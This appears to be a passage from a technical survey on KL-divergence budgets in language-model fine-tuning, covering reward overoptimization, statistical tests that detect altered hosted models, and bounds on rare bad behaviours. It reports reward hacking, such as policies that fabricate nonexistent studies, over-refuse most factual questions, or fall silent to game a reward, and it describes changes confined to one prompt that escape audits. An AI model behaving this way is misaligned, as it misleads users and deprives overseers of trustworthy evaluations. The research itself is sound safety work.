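Detectability limits the damage from a proxy's errors when K is very small. If the proxy never misjudges a response by more than ε, the proxy gain and the gold gain differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the policies. Mroueh uses this in a bound for best-of-n. By the Gaussian formula, the difference is at most 0.11ε at 0.01 nats and 1.83ε at 6 nats. This limit never exceeds 2ε, so it barely changes between 6 and 20 nats, and the peaks can lie anywhere in that range.

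### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues tried several KL coefficients and found that a penalty did not measurably improve the gold-reward curve, as it might have by discouraging changes that earn no reward. At a given KL value, and so a given degree of distinguishability from the base model, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. For the gold reward, the penalty had only the early-stopping effect mentioned earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

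Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found milder overoptimization in newer models. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and scored them with two 8-billion-parameter gold reward models. Gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, and ended within 0.1 standard deviations of its peak in every run. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain.

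They attribute the plateau to the penalty. This is consistent with early stopping, since a policy that settles near the top of the curve never reaches the steep part of the decline. In single exploratory runs, the drop from the peak was small, at 0.067 standard deviations with a coefficient of 0.001 and at most 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05.

Their results also show that the KL coefficient determines little about how a policy changes. Training used the same coefficient with two proxies that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained with one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of test questions. Policies trained with the other left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the base model. A tester could notice either change, though neither is an improvement.

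### Training directly on preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curves in methods with no separate reward model. DPO and similar methods increase the log-likelihood ratio between the tuned and base models for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In DPO, that ratio times the KL coefficient acts as the reward, so training fits the tester's evidence from each response, multiplied by a constant, to human preferences.

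The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL coefficients each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers used the model's win rate in place of the gold reward.

The win rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased. With the loosest budgets, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

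Model size has a different effect in DPO from the one Gao and colleagues found, probably because they could enlarge the policy while keeping the proxy reward model fixed. In DPO the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in √K, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support using √K as the axis more strongly than they support either formula.

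Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fact that very different policies can fit the preference data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the tuned policy does too. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B is therefore optimal, but so is one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The second policy would be easy to distinguish from the reference policy, and the data contain no evidence that it is better than the first.

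### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data improved gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

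Their theory uses a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response suitable with probability p, so a larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, and the tuned policy can use the comparisons in any way it likes. The gain then satisfies

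gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the bound proved above. The M part comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, the highest reward above μ among the suitable compared responses, or zero if none is above μ. For any t > 0,

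E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing the best t gives the bound. In this model, the data act like a second KL budget.

To show that a policy can come close to the bound, the researchers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them. For each prompt, the policy randomly draws about e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. This is nearly best-of-n, and its KL divergence is at most K. When both K and the amount of data are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy comparisons give the same growth rate, because a response's share of wins still ranks it well once it has enough opponents.

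A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy by running best-of-n at many values of n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried the exact reweighting that solves the penalized objective in place of best-of-n, using the same responses.

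They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks. The entries below are R², the fraction of the variation each curve explains.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
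| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With noiseless labels, √log M explains 97 to 99% of the variation for every proxy size and both methods. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explains about 95 to 96%. The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly, because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, and log M is almost linear in it there. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well.

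The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the effect of more data includes the effect of more varied data. They did not train any policy with reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently. The theory also predicts that, with an ideal proxy, a KL budget larger than the data can support would bring no benefit but do no harm, so reward would level off rather than decline. The decline occurs because real proxies give high scores to responses that their training data barely covers.

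Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like log(pM). Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so the figures below are only illustrations. They show the KL value at which the two parts of the bound are equal, along with detection errors calculated from the Gaussian formula.

| Comparisons | Budget if p = 1 (nats) | Budget if p = 0.01 (nats) | Detection error, one response, p = 0.01 |
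|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 6% |
| 60,000 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 2% |

By this rule, a developer with more preference data should let the policy become easier to detect, because more of the change can be improvement. The rule would almost never give a budget small enough to keep the policy hard to detect. For the budget to be as low as 0.045 nats, which guarantees that a tester will need 100 responses on average, the data would have to include just one suitable response for every 22 prompts.

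## How many samples real tests need to notice a changed model

The response counts so far assume an ideal tester, with access that outside auditors almost never have. Several research groups have built and evaluated tests that need less access, mostly to catch companies that quietly swap, compress or retrain the models they host.

### What a tester can see

An outsider can download an open base model but can't compute the probabilities of a tuned version on someone else's servers. Some hosts reveal a few of these probabilities through their API (the interface to a hosted model), whose replies can include log probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 710 working endpoints (each a model as served by one host) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. Only 164 of them, or 23%, returned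 log probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens, and the rest returned only text.

A tester who sees log probabilities can need fewer queries than the ideal tester, who knows both policies but has to infer which one is running from sampled text. An API that returns log probabilities shows part of the distribution directly. If the values were exact, a single query could expose any change that affected them, however small its KL divergence. The lower bound of 4.5/K responses therefore applies only to testers who judge by text alone.

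### Testing without knowing the alternative

A tester without the tuned policy's probabilities has to look for a change in any direction, and that takes more samples.

Suppose the tester sorts each response into one of r categories and knows how often the reference policy produces each. The tester can use the observed frequencies in place of the unknown policy's probabilities and compute the sample's total log-likelihood ratio against the reference policy. Because the observed frequencies fit the sample partly by chance, this total averages about (r − 1)/2 nats even if nothing has changed, and a real change has to stand out from this noise. Without a change, twice the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. A change with a KL divergence of K raises the average of this doubled total by 2NK after N responses.

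The table gives the evidence, NK, that a tester needs to detect a change 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. Here K is the divergence between the category frequencies, which can't exceed the divergence between the full responses.

| Tester's knowledge | Evidence needed (nats) | Responses at K = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the tuned policy | 4.3 | 430 |
| Doesn't know it, 2 categories | 5.3 | 530 |
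| Doesn't know it, 10 categories | 9.9 | 990 |
| Doesn't know it, 100 categories | 25 | 2,500 |
| Doesn't know it, 1,000 categories | 70 | 7,000 |

For large r, the number of responses needed grows with the square root of the number of categories. If the reference policy's probabilities are unavailable, the tester has to sample it too, and needs about twice as many responses from the suspect model plus an equal number from the reference.

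Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation in *Ventor-QTest* to plan audits of hosted models. Their tester sends 12 fixed prompts many times each and reads one token per reply. For a 90% chance of detection, with the 5% false-alarm allowance shared among six hosts, they calculate 1,908 calls per host at 0.01 nats and 180 at 0.1 nats. A tester who knew the alternative distribution would need about 675 and 68 calls at the same error rates, so not knowing it roughly triples the number of calls needed.

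### Comparing two samples of text

Sorting works for one-word answers, but two long completions are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measure the overlap between two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. Their statistic adds the average overlap within each of the two samples and subtracts twice the average overlap between them. Its expected value is zero if the two sources are identical. To find how large the statistic can get by chance, the tester simulates it with two samples from the reference model.

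One study tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage, with completions of up to 50 tokens. The changes were watermarking and quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. With 250 completions from each source, or ten per prompt, the test's median power (the share of tests that catch a real change) was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Rounding the weights to 16 bits was much harder to detect than the other changes.

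They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, or 42 updates, the test detected the change more than half the time. It detected the change sooner when the training text resembled the test prompts, but the result held even when the examples were code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages. A tester may therefore notice fine-tuning without knowing its purpose.

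Reading more of each response can weaken a practical test, though it never hurts an ideal one. With the sample fixed at 250 completions, several of the tests the researchers compared lost power rapidly as completions got longer, although the overlap test held up best. The tests lost power because longer texts can differ in so many irrelevant ways.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduce text to features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then test whether each feature's distribution has changed. Reducing the text makes small samples more useful, but the test can't detect a change that doesn't affect those features.

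### Betting on a behavior score

A tester may care about only one kind of behavior. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each response for a behavior such as toxicity and look for a change in the distribution of scores. Their test is sequential and takes the form of a bet. The tester starts with a stake of 1, gives both models the same prompt, and multiplies the stake by

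[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b and b′ are the two models' scores, φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts, and ε is a tolerance. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the tester declares a change once the stake reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

A bettor who knew both policies would multiply the stake by each response's likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of the stake would be the running total in Wald's test. Richter and colleagues' tester sees only the scores and has to learn how to bet, so the stake usually grows more slowly.

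The researchers removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved ten checkpoints of each along the way. For the Llama 3 model, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for the more distant ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The tolerance ε keeps the test from flagging trivial differences, which an exact test would eventually do. Dividing by e^ε at every prompt takes ε nats off the logarithm of the stake, so a change has to produce evidence faster than ε nats per prompt to be noticed. In one trial the researchers set ε to the estimated difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompting of the same model on translation tasks. They then compared that model with another that translated much better, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32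 runs after 100 samples. The test isn't designed to find a change confined to rare prompts, such as a hidden trigger, because ordinary prompts would almost never reveal it.

### Log probabilities from a single token

Chauvin and colleagues send a hosted model the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities returned with it. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside others. They therefore repeat the request for each of the two sets of samples they compare, average each token's log probability within each set, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages. Shuffling the samples between the sets shows how large a difference chance would produce.

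To measure sensitivity, they made 290 variants of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants had 1 to 512 steps of fine-tuning on one conversation each, while others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The table compares log-probability tracking with two tests that use only text. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

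| Test | AUC | Output tokens per test |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 20 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 9,900 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 20,000 |

Log-probability tracking used ten one-token replies from each model and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its 77.4% power in the earlier experiment, because many of these variants differ far less from the original than a quantized model does.

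LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, was hard for all three tests to detect. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates. In one model, LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning after one step, and 250 times less after 256 steps. Both methods used the same learning rate, but developers often choose a higher one for LoRA, so it may be easier to detect in ordinary use. Distance between weights is also only a rough guide to divergence between outputs.

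The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes, which they could not confirm. Two of the providers they asked said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

### Choosing the prompt and the temperature

A tester doesn't have to use the prompts or the temperature at which the developer measured KL. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, work out which choices make a small change easiest to detect from single output tokens. If training moves the model's parameters a small distance s in direction h, detectability depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

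SNR² = hᵀ Jᵀ F⁻¹ J h

J contains the rate at which each token's probability changes with each parameter, and F is the covariance of one sampled token. The formula divides the change in the probabilities by the sampling noise. For a small change, the KL divergence per token is approximately s² SNR²/2. The paper's error rate for the best test then depends on √(2NK), the same separation between the two policies as in the Gaussian case.

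For a language model sampled at temperature T, the formula simplifies to an expression in logits, the raw scores that the temperature divides:

SNR² = variance of the logit changes / T²

where the changes are per unit of s, and the variance weights each token by its probability. Lowering the temperature makes the denominator smaller, which increases the ratio. It also concentrates the probability on the top token. If one token is clearly ahead, the variance falls to zero faster than T² does, and the change becomes undetectable. If two tokens tie for first place, both keep half the probability, the variance normally stays above zero, and the ratio grows without limit.

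Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens and fine-tuning raises the first one's logit by 0.01. The table gives the resulting KL divergence and the average number of samples an ideal sequential tester with 1% error rates needs, both when the two logits were equal before fine-tuning and when the first was already higher by 1.

| Temperature | KL, tied (nats) | Samples | KL, not tied (nats) | Samples |
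|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000012 | 360,000 | 0.00001 | 460,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 3,600 | 0.0000002 | 21 million |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 41 | practically 0 | practically unlimited |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 7 | practically 0 | practically unlimited |

In the tied case, the KL divergence levels off at ln 2, because the largest possible change is for one of the two tokens to fall to zero probability. The signal-to-noise formula has no such limit because it describes only small changes.

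Exact ties are common in practice, which the researchers attribute to rounding and to fluctuations in the server's calculations. To find prompts with ties, they send random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. To check for a change later, they send each of these prompts three more times. If a two-way tie has broken, all three new answers will be the same. When nothing has changed, this happens by chance a quarter of the time for one prompt, but only about one time in a thousand for all of five prompts.

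With five prompts and three samples per prompt, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 on variants of nine models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing text-only test reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found at least one tied prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, one of which matched a host's public announcement that it had replaced the model.

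*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that ask for a random number, letter or color, because models have strong and distinctive preferences when they answer them. The researchers could tell apart nearly all of 240 ordered pairs drawn from 16 current models, using five such prompts and 50 requests for each at a temperature of 1. With ten requests per prompt, they still made the correct decision 91.5% of the time for GLM-5.3, the hardest of the four models they examined at different sample sizes. They were detecting a swap of one whole model for another, which is usually a much larger change than fine-tuning. Changes to the system prompt or sampling settings could also trigger the test when the model was the same.

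Special prompts have two weaknesses. A host that recognizes them can route them to the original model. Divergence on a tied prompt at temperature zero also has no fixed relation to a KL budget measured on ordinary requests, so a policy could break every tie while using very little of its budget.

### Describing the change in words

Most of the tests above detect that a model has changed but don't identify how. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models to describe the changes, then check the descriptions statistically. They group similar prompts and collect responses from the original and changed models. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference. A second model scores how well each of a set of new responses fits that description,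 without being told which model wrote it. The researchers keep a description only if the scores distinguish the original model from the changed one, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

They first gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for every persona, at least one validated description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. They then compared a Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. On one set of 135 prompt groups, an average of 108 descriptions passed validation, with an average AUC of 0.74 for single responses. When they instead edited the model's factual knowledge, 41 passed, with an average AUC of 0.63.

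These figures roughly indicate how much KL divergence a description captures. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, AUC equals Φ(√K), where K is the divergence between the two score distributions. An AUC of 0.74 then corresponds to about 0.4 nats per response, and 0.63 to about 0.1. To reach 1% error rates, a tester using only one description and a scoring model would need roughly 11 responses at the higher AUC and 44 at the lower. The full responses must diverge by at least as much as the scores do, and probably by much more.

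Looking for behavioral differences where KL divergence is highest seems to work less well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an attempt that examined the tokens on which two models disagreed most, relative to their uncertainty. The method found differences such as the symbols used for mathematical notation and the style of headings, but no more interesting ones.

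### An experiment that would test the conversion

None of these studies of fine-tuned models reports KL divergence alongside detection power. Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure distance by token overlap, and Richter and colleagues measure it by differences in behavior scores. Chauvin and colleagues use distance between weights in one paper and total variation distance in the other.

Wu and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. They estimated the KL divergence between the official version of a DeepSeek model and the versions on six other hosts, using 600 one-token replies from each. The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57 nats per reply, and the test flagged all six hosts but not a repeat check of the official version. This fits the formula, since 600 replies at 0.12 nats provide about 70 nats of evidence. But they calculated detection power instead of measuring it, and nobody outside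 the hosts knows what had changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates a per-query rate from data and uses it to set the number of queries, much like dividing 4.5 nats by K, but its method is for catching swapped models. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) measures power at known divergences from 0.005 to 0.1 nats, but on simulated data with five categories.

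These studies therefore do not test the conversion from nats to responses on fine-tuned language models. A fairly simple test would be to train one open model with reinforcement learning and save versions at KL values from about 0.01 to 6 nats per response. The versions should include full fine-tuning, LoRA and best-of-n, because policies with the same KL can differ in detectability. For each version, the developer would generate a large pool of responses to held-out prompts and record every log-likelihood ratio without clipping. The pool would provide both the measured K and the samples for the tests.

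Four testers would then try to identify each version:

| Tester | What the experiment would measure |
|---|---|
| Has both policies' probabilities | Whether the average number of responses is close to 4.5/K |
| Has the reference policy and a trained stand-in for the tuned one | The cost of guessing the alternative |
| Has text from both policies | The further cost of losing the probabilities |
| Has log probabilities from an API | Whether detection depends on K at all |

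At 0.01 nats, the first tester should need about 450 responses on average. A pool of 100,000 responses would allow about 220 separate trials, enough to estimate that average, and K, to within about 5%. The developer should repeat the tests with text from the reference policy, where K′ determines how many responses are needed. The developer should also run them on two copies of the same model on different hardware, to count false alarms caused by numerical noise.

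The first tester's result is the easiest to predict, because it follows from mathematics unless the log-likelihood ratios are very uneven. The text-only tester's result is less certain and would matter more to auditors. If that tester needed, say, 20 times the ideal number of responses for every training method, a developer could work out the ideal number from the KL budget and multiply it by 20 to get a realistic one. If the multiple varied widely between methods at the same K, the budget would still give a lower bound, but the developer would have to run the test on each model to find out how many responses an auditor needs.

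## What a KL budget does and does not prevent

The number of responses a tester needs to tell the tuned policy from the reference policy depends on how far the probabilities move, regardless of what the responses contain. Suppose the reference policy opens one response in 1,000 with "Certainly!", and the tuned policy opens every response that way but is otherwise identical. The KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so a tester can nearly always identify the policy from a single response, even though the change is harmless. Switching from paragraphs to bulleted lists could produce as large a divergence.

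Suppose a customer-service model reveals another customer's address in one response in a million before tuning and in one in 1,000 afterwards. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats, less than a thousandth of the figure for the greeting. On a service that sends a million responses a day, this small divergence means an increase from about one leak a day to about 1,000.

Gao and colleagues observed that KL can rise without any change in reward. They also note that a tiny but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which a policy was trained on a reward that favored saving money on insulin. At each step it chose a dose only slightly lower than the original policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside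 the healthy range. Penalizing the KL divergence between the two policies' dose choices produced no improvement over the original policy, while penalizing the divergence between the situations they led to did produce one. The two penalties are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they can differ a great deal for an agent that acts over many steps.

### The limit on one bad event

A KL budget does limit how often any particular bad event can happen. Let p be the event's probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the tuned policy. Whether the event happened reveals no more than the response itself, so the KL divergence between the two yes/no distributions can't exceed K:

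q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K

The largest q that satisfies this is the highest probability the budget allows for the event. No lower limit would hold, because a policy can reach this one by multiplying the probability of every response in the event by the same factor and the probability of every other response by a second, smaller factor.

| KL per response (nats) | Highest probability, from one in a million | Highest probability, from one in a billion |
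|---|---|---|
| 0.0033 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 48% | 32% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

With a KL budget of 6 nats, the target for descriptive writing in 2019, a bad behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses could appear in almost half of the fine-tuned policy's. With a budget of 0.0033 nats, it could appear in about 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times as often as before. A policy with this smaller budget would still be fairly hard to detect, since by the Gaussian formula an ideal tester with 1,000 responses would misjudge it 10% of the time.

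Making the event a thousand times rarer to begin with doesn't help much. A slightly looser form of the limit shows why:

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The KL divergence needed to raise a rare event to a given probability grows only logarithmically as the event's probability under the reference policy falls. A reference policy that almost never produces the event therefore does little to help a budget rule it out, unless the budget is also very small. An event with a reference probability of exactly zero stays impossible under any finite budget, but language models usually give every token a nonzero probability.

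Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use Pinsker's inequality to show that an event's probability can change by at most √(K/2). At 0.0033 nats, this limit allows a change of 4 percentage points, far more than the 0.06% above, and at 6 nats it allows any change. They also note that the KL divergence averaged over prompts equals the KL divergence between the joint distributions of prompts and responses, so either limit applies to the event's average probability across prompts.

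Moya and colleagues are mainly concerned with the direction of the change when an automatic checker passes some wrong answers along with the right ones. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, K never exceeds the rise in the pass rate divided by the KL coefficient. A rise from 30% to 80% with a coefficient of 0.1 gives at most 5 nats. But the KL penalty doesn't depend on which of the passing answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers that pass without also risking fewer correct ones. Such a guarantee requires another source of information about correctness, such as human audits.

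### A change confined to one prompt

The limit on an event's average probability still allows a drastic change on a few prompts. Suppose tuning produces a KL divergence of 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and leaves responses to the rest unchanged. The average KL divergence is then 20/10,000, or 0.002 nats. On the affected prompt, 20 nats is enough to make the tuned model always give a response that the reference policy would give once in 485 million tries.

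A developer who measures KL on 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing the affected prompt. If the sample does include it, the measured average rises by only 0.02 nats, too little to notice against a budget of 6 nats. Even the 99th percentile across prompts would probably not change noticeably.

A tester who draws prompts at random needs about 39,000 responses to bring the detection error down to 1%, because only the affected prompt provides any evidence. The sequential formula gives a lower bound of 2,250. One response is enough if the tester knows the affected prompt. Otherwise, choosing prompts can take far fewer responses than drawing them at random, but only if the tester has some idea of which prompts might be affected.

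A separate KL limit for each prompt would rule this case out, and Zhang and colleagues write their constraint that way. In practice, a developer can check such a limit only on prompts used in training or testing.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

Another danger is that a policy can exploit errors in the reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and prove that such policies exist when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, so extreme values are far less rare than under a bell curve.

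Their construction starts with the reference policy's distribution of rewards. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, keep the proportions among those responses the same, and scale down everything else to compensate. A fraction c/t of responses now earn more than t each, so the mean reward rises by about c or more. If F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

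(c/t) ln[1/F(t)]

With a heavy tail, ln[1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold drives the KL divergence to zero while the gain remains. Since c can be any number, the mean reward can be arbitrarily high.

For example, suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its standard deviation is 0.87. With c = 10, the mean rises by about 15 at every threshold below.

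| Threshold | Responses above it after tuning | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The last policy gains 17 standard deviations of reward at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the reward were Gaussian, no policy could gain more than about 0.02 standard deviations at that KL.

The gain in proxy score comes from the error, and Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility is light-tailed, the change in its average vanishes as KL goes to zero. The developer then has an enormous proxy score and a model no better than the base. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because a policy this close to the base model also does little damage on average. This depends on utility being light-tailed in both directions.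 If a rare response could do almost unlimited harm, the same construction applied to harm would make average harm arbitrarily large even as KL goes to zero.

Light-tailed errors lead to a much better result. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering the KL coefficient toward zero raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. Independence matters here. In one of the paper's counterexamples, utility follows a standard bell curve, and the error is large when utility lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Selecting for very high proxy reward then mostly selects large errors, and average utility never gets above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but selection also favors the top of that range, so the limit is 1.)

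Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and KL worked as intended against the best one they found. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 in reward but would have a large KL divergence, 13.35 nats, because the chat model would almost never write that sequence.

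This is decent evidence that ordinary reward models are light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. It doesn't show that their errors are independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't, which would explain why overoptimization occurs anyway. The theorem also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as the pass/fail checks used for many reasoning models. Clipping a reward removes the heavy tail too, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

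### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL budget is only as reassuring as the reference policy it is measured from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a base model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and that a policy can be close to the base model without being close to those people. Suppose people never do a certain thing, the base model does it once in 1,000 responses, and the tuned policy matches the base model exactly. The tuned policy then has zero KL divergence from the base model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

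Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. For each explanation, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, such as a particular headline, and then predicts actions that maximize the proxy reward. No data so far can distinguish the two, so the second's weight relative to the first depends only on how much longer its program is. If it takes ten extra bits, the ratio is about 1/1,000. Once the event occurs, a tuned policy can take the reward-maximizing actions indefinitely while adding only about 7 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator.

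More training data barely helps, because the limit depends on the complexity of the simplest kind of event that has not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment on Mixtral, an open base model, tested part of this. The tuned policy played a teacher in a written conversation, the base model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The code capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The policies learned to say nothing, since the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of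 comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, the average KL per token fell, but empty turns were just as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. They conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token. If the base model were a perfect imitation, a KL of 10 nats would imply that the teacher keeps silent in this way in one in 22,000 real conversations. They doubt that it happens even that often.

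There are reasonable replies to this argument. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the budget, but training may not find it. The idealized imitator can't run on any computer, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. In the experiment, silence was simple and happened to score well, so the result doesn't test their claim that near-optimal strategies are generally simple. The budgets were also very large by a tester's standards. If the reference model produces a silent teacher in one of every 22,000 conversations, a budget of 0.01 nats per conversation would allow the fine-tuned model to produce one in at most 0.3% of conversations.

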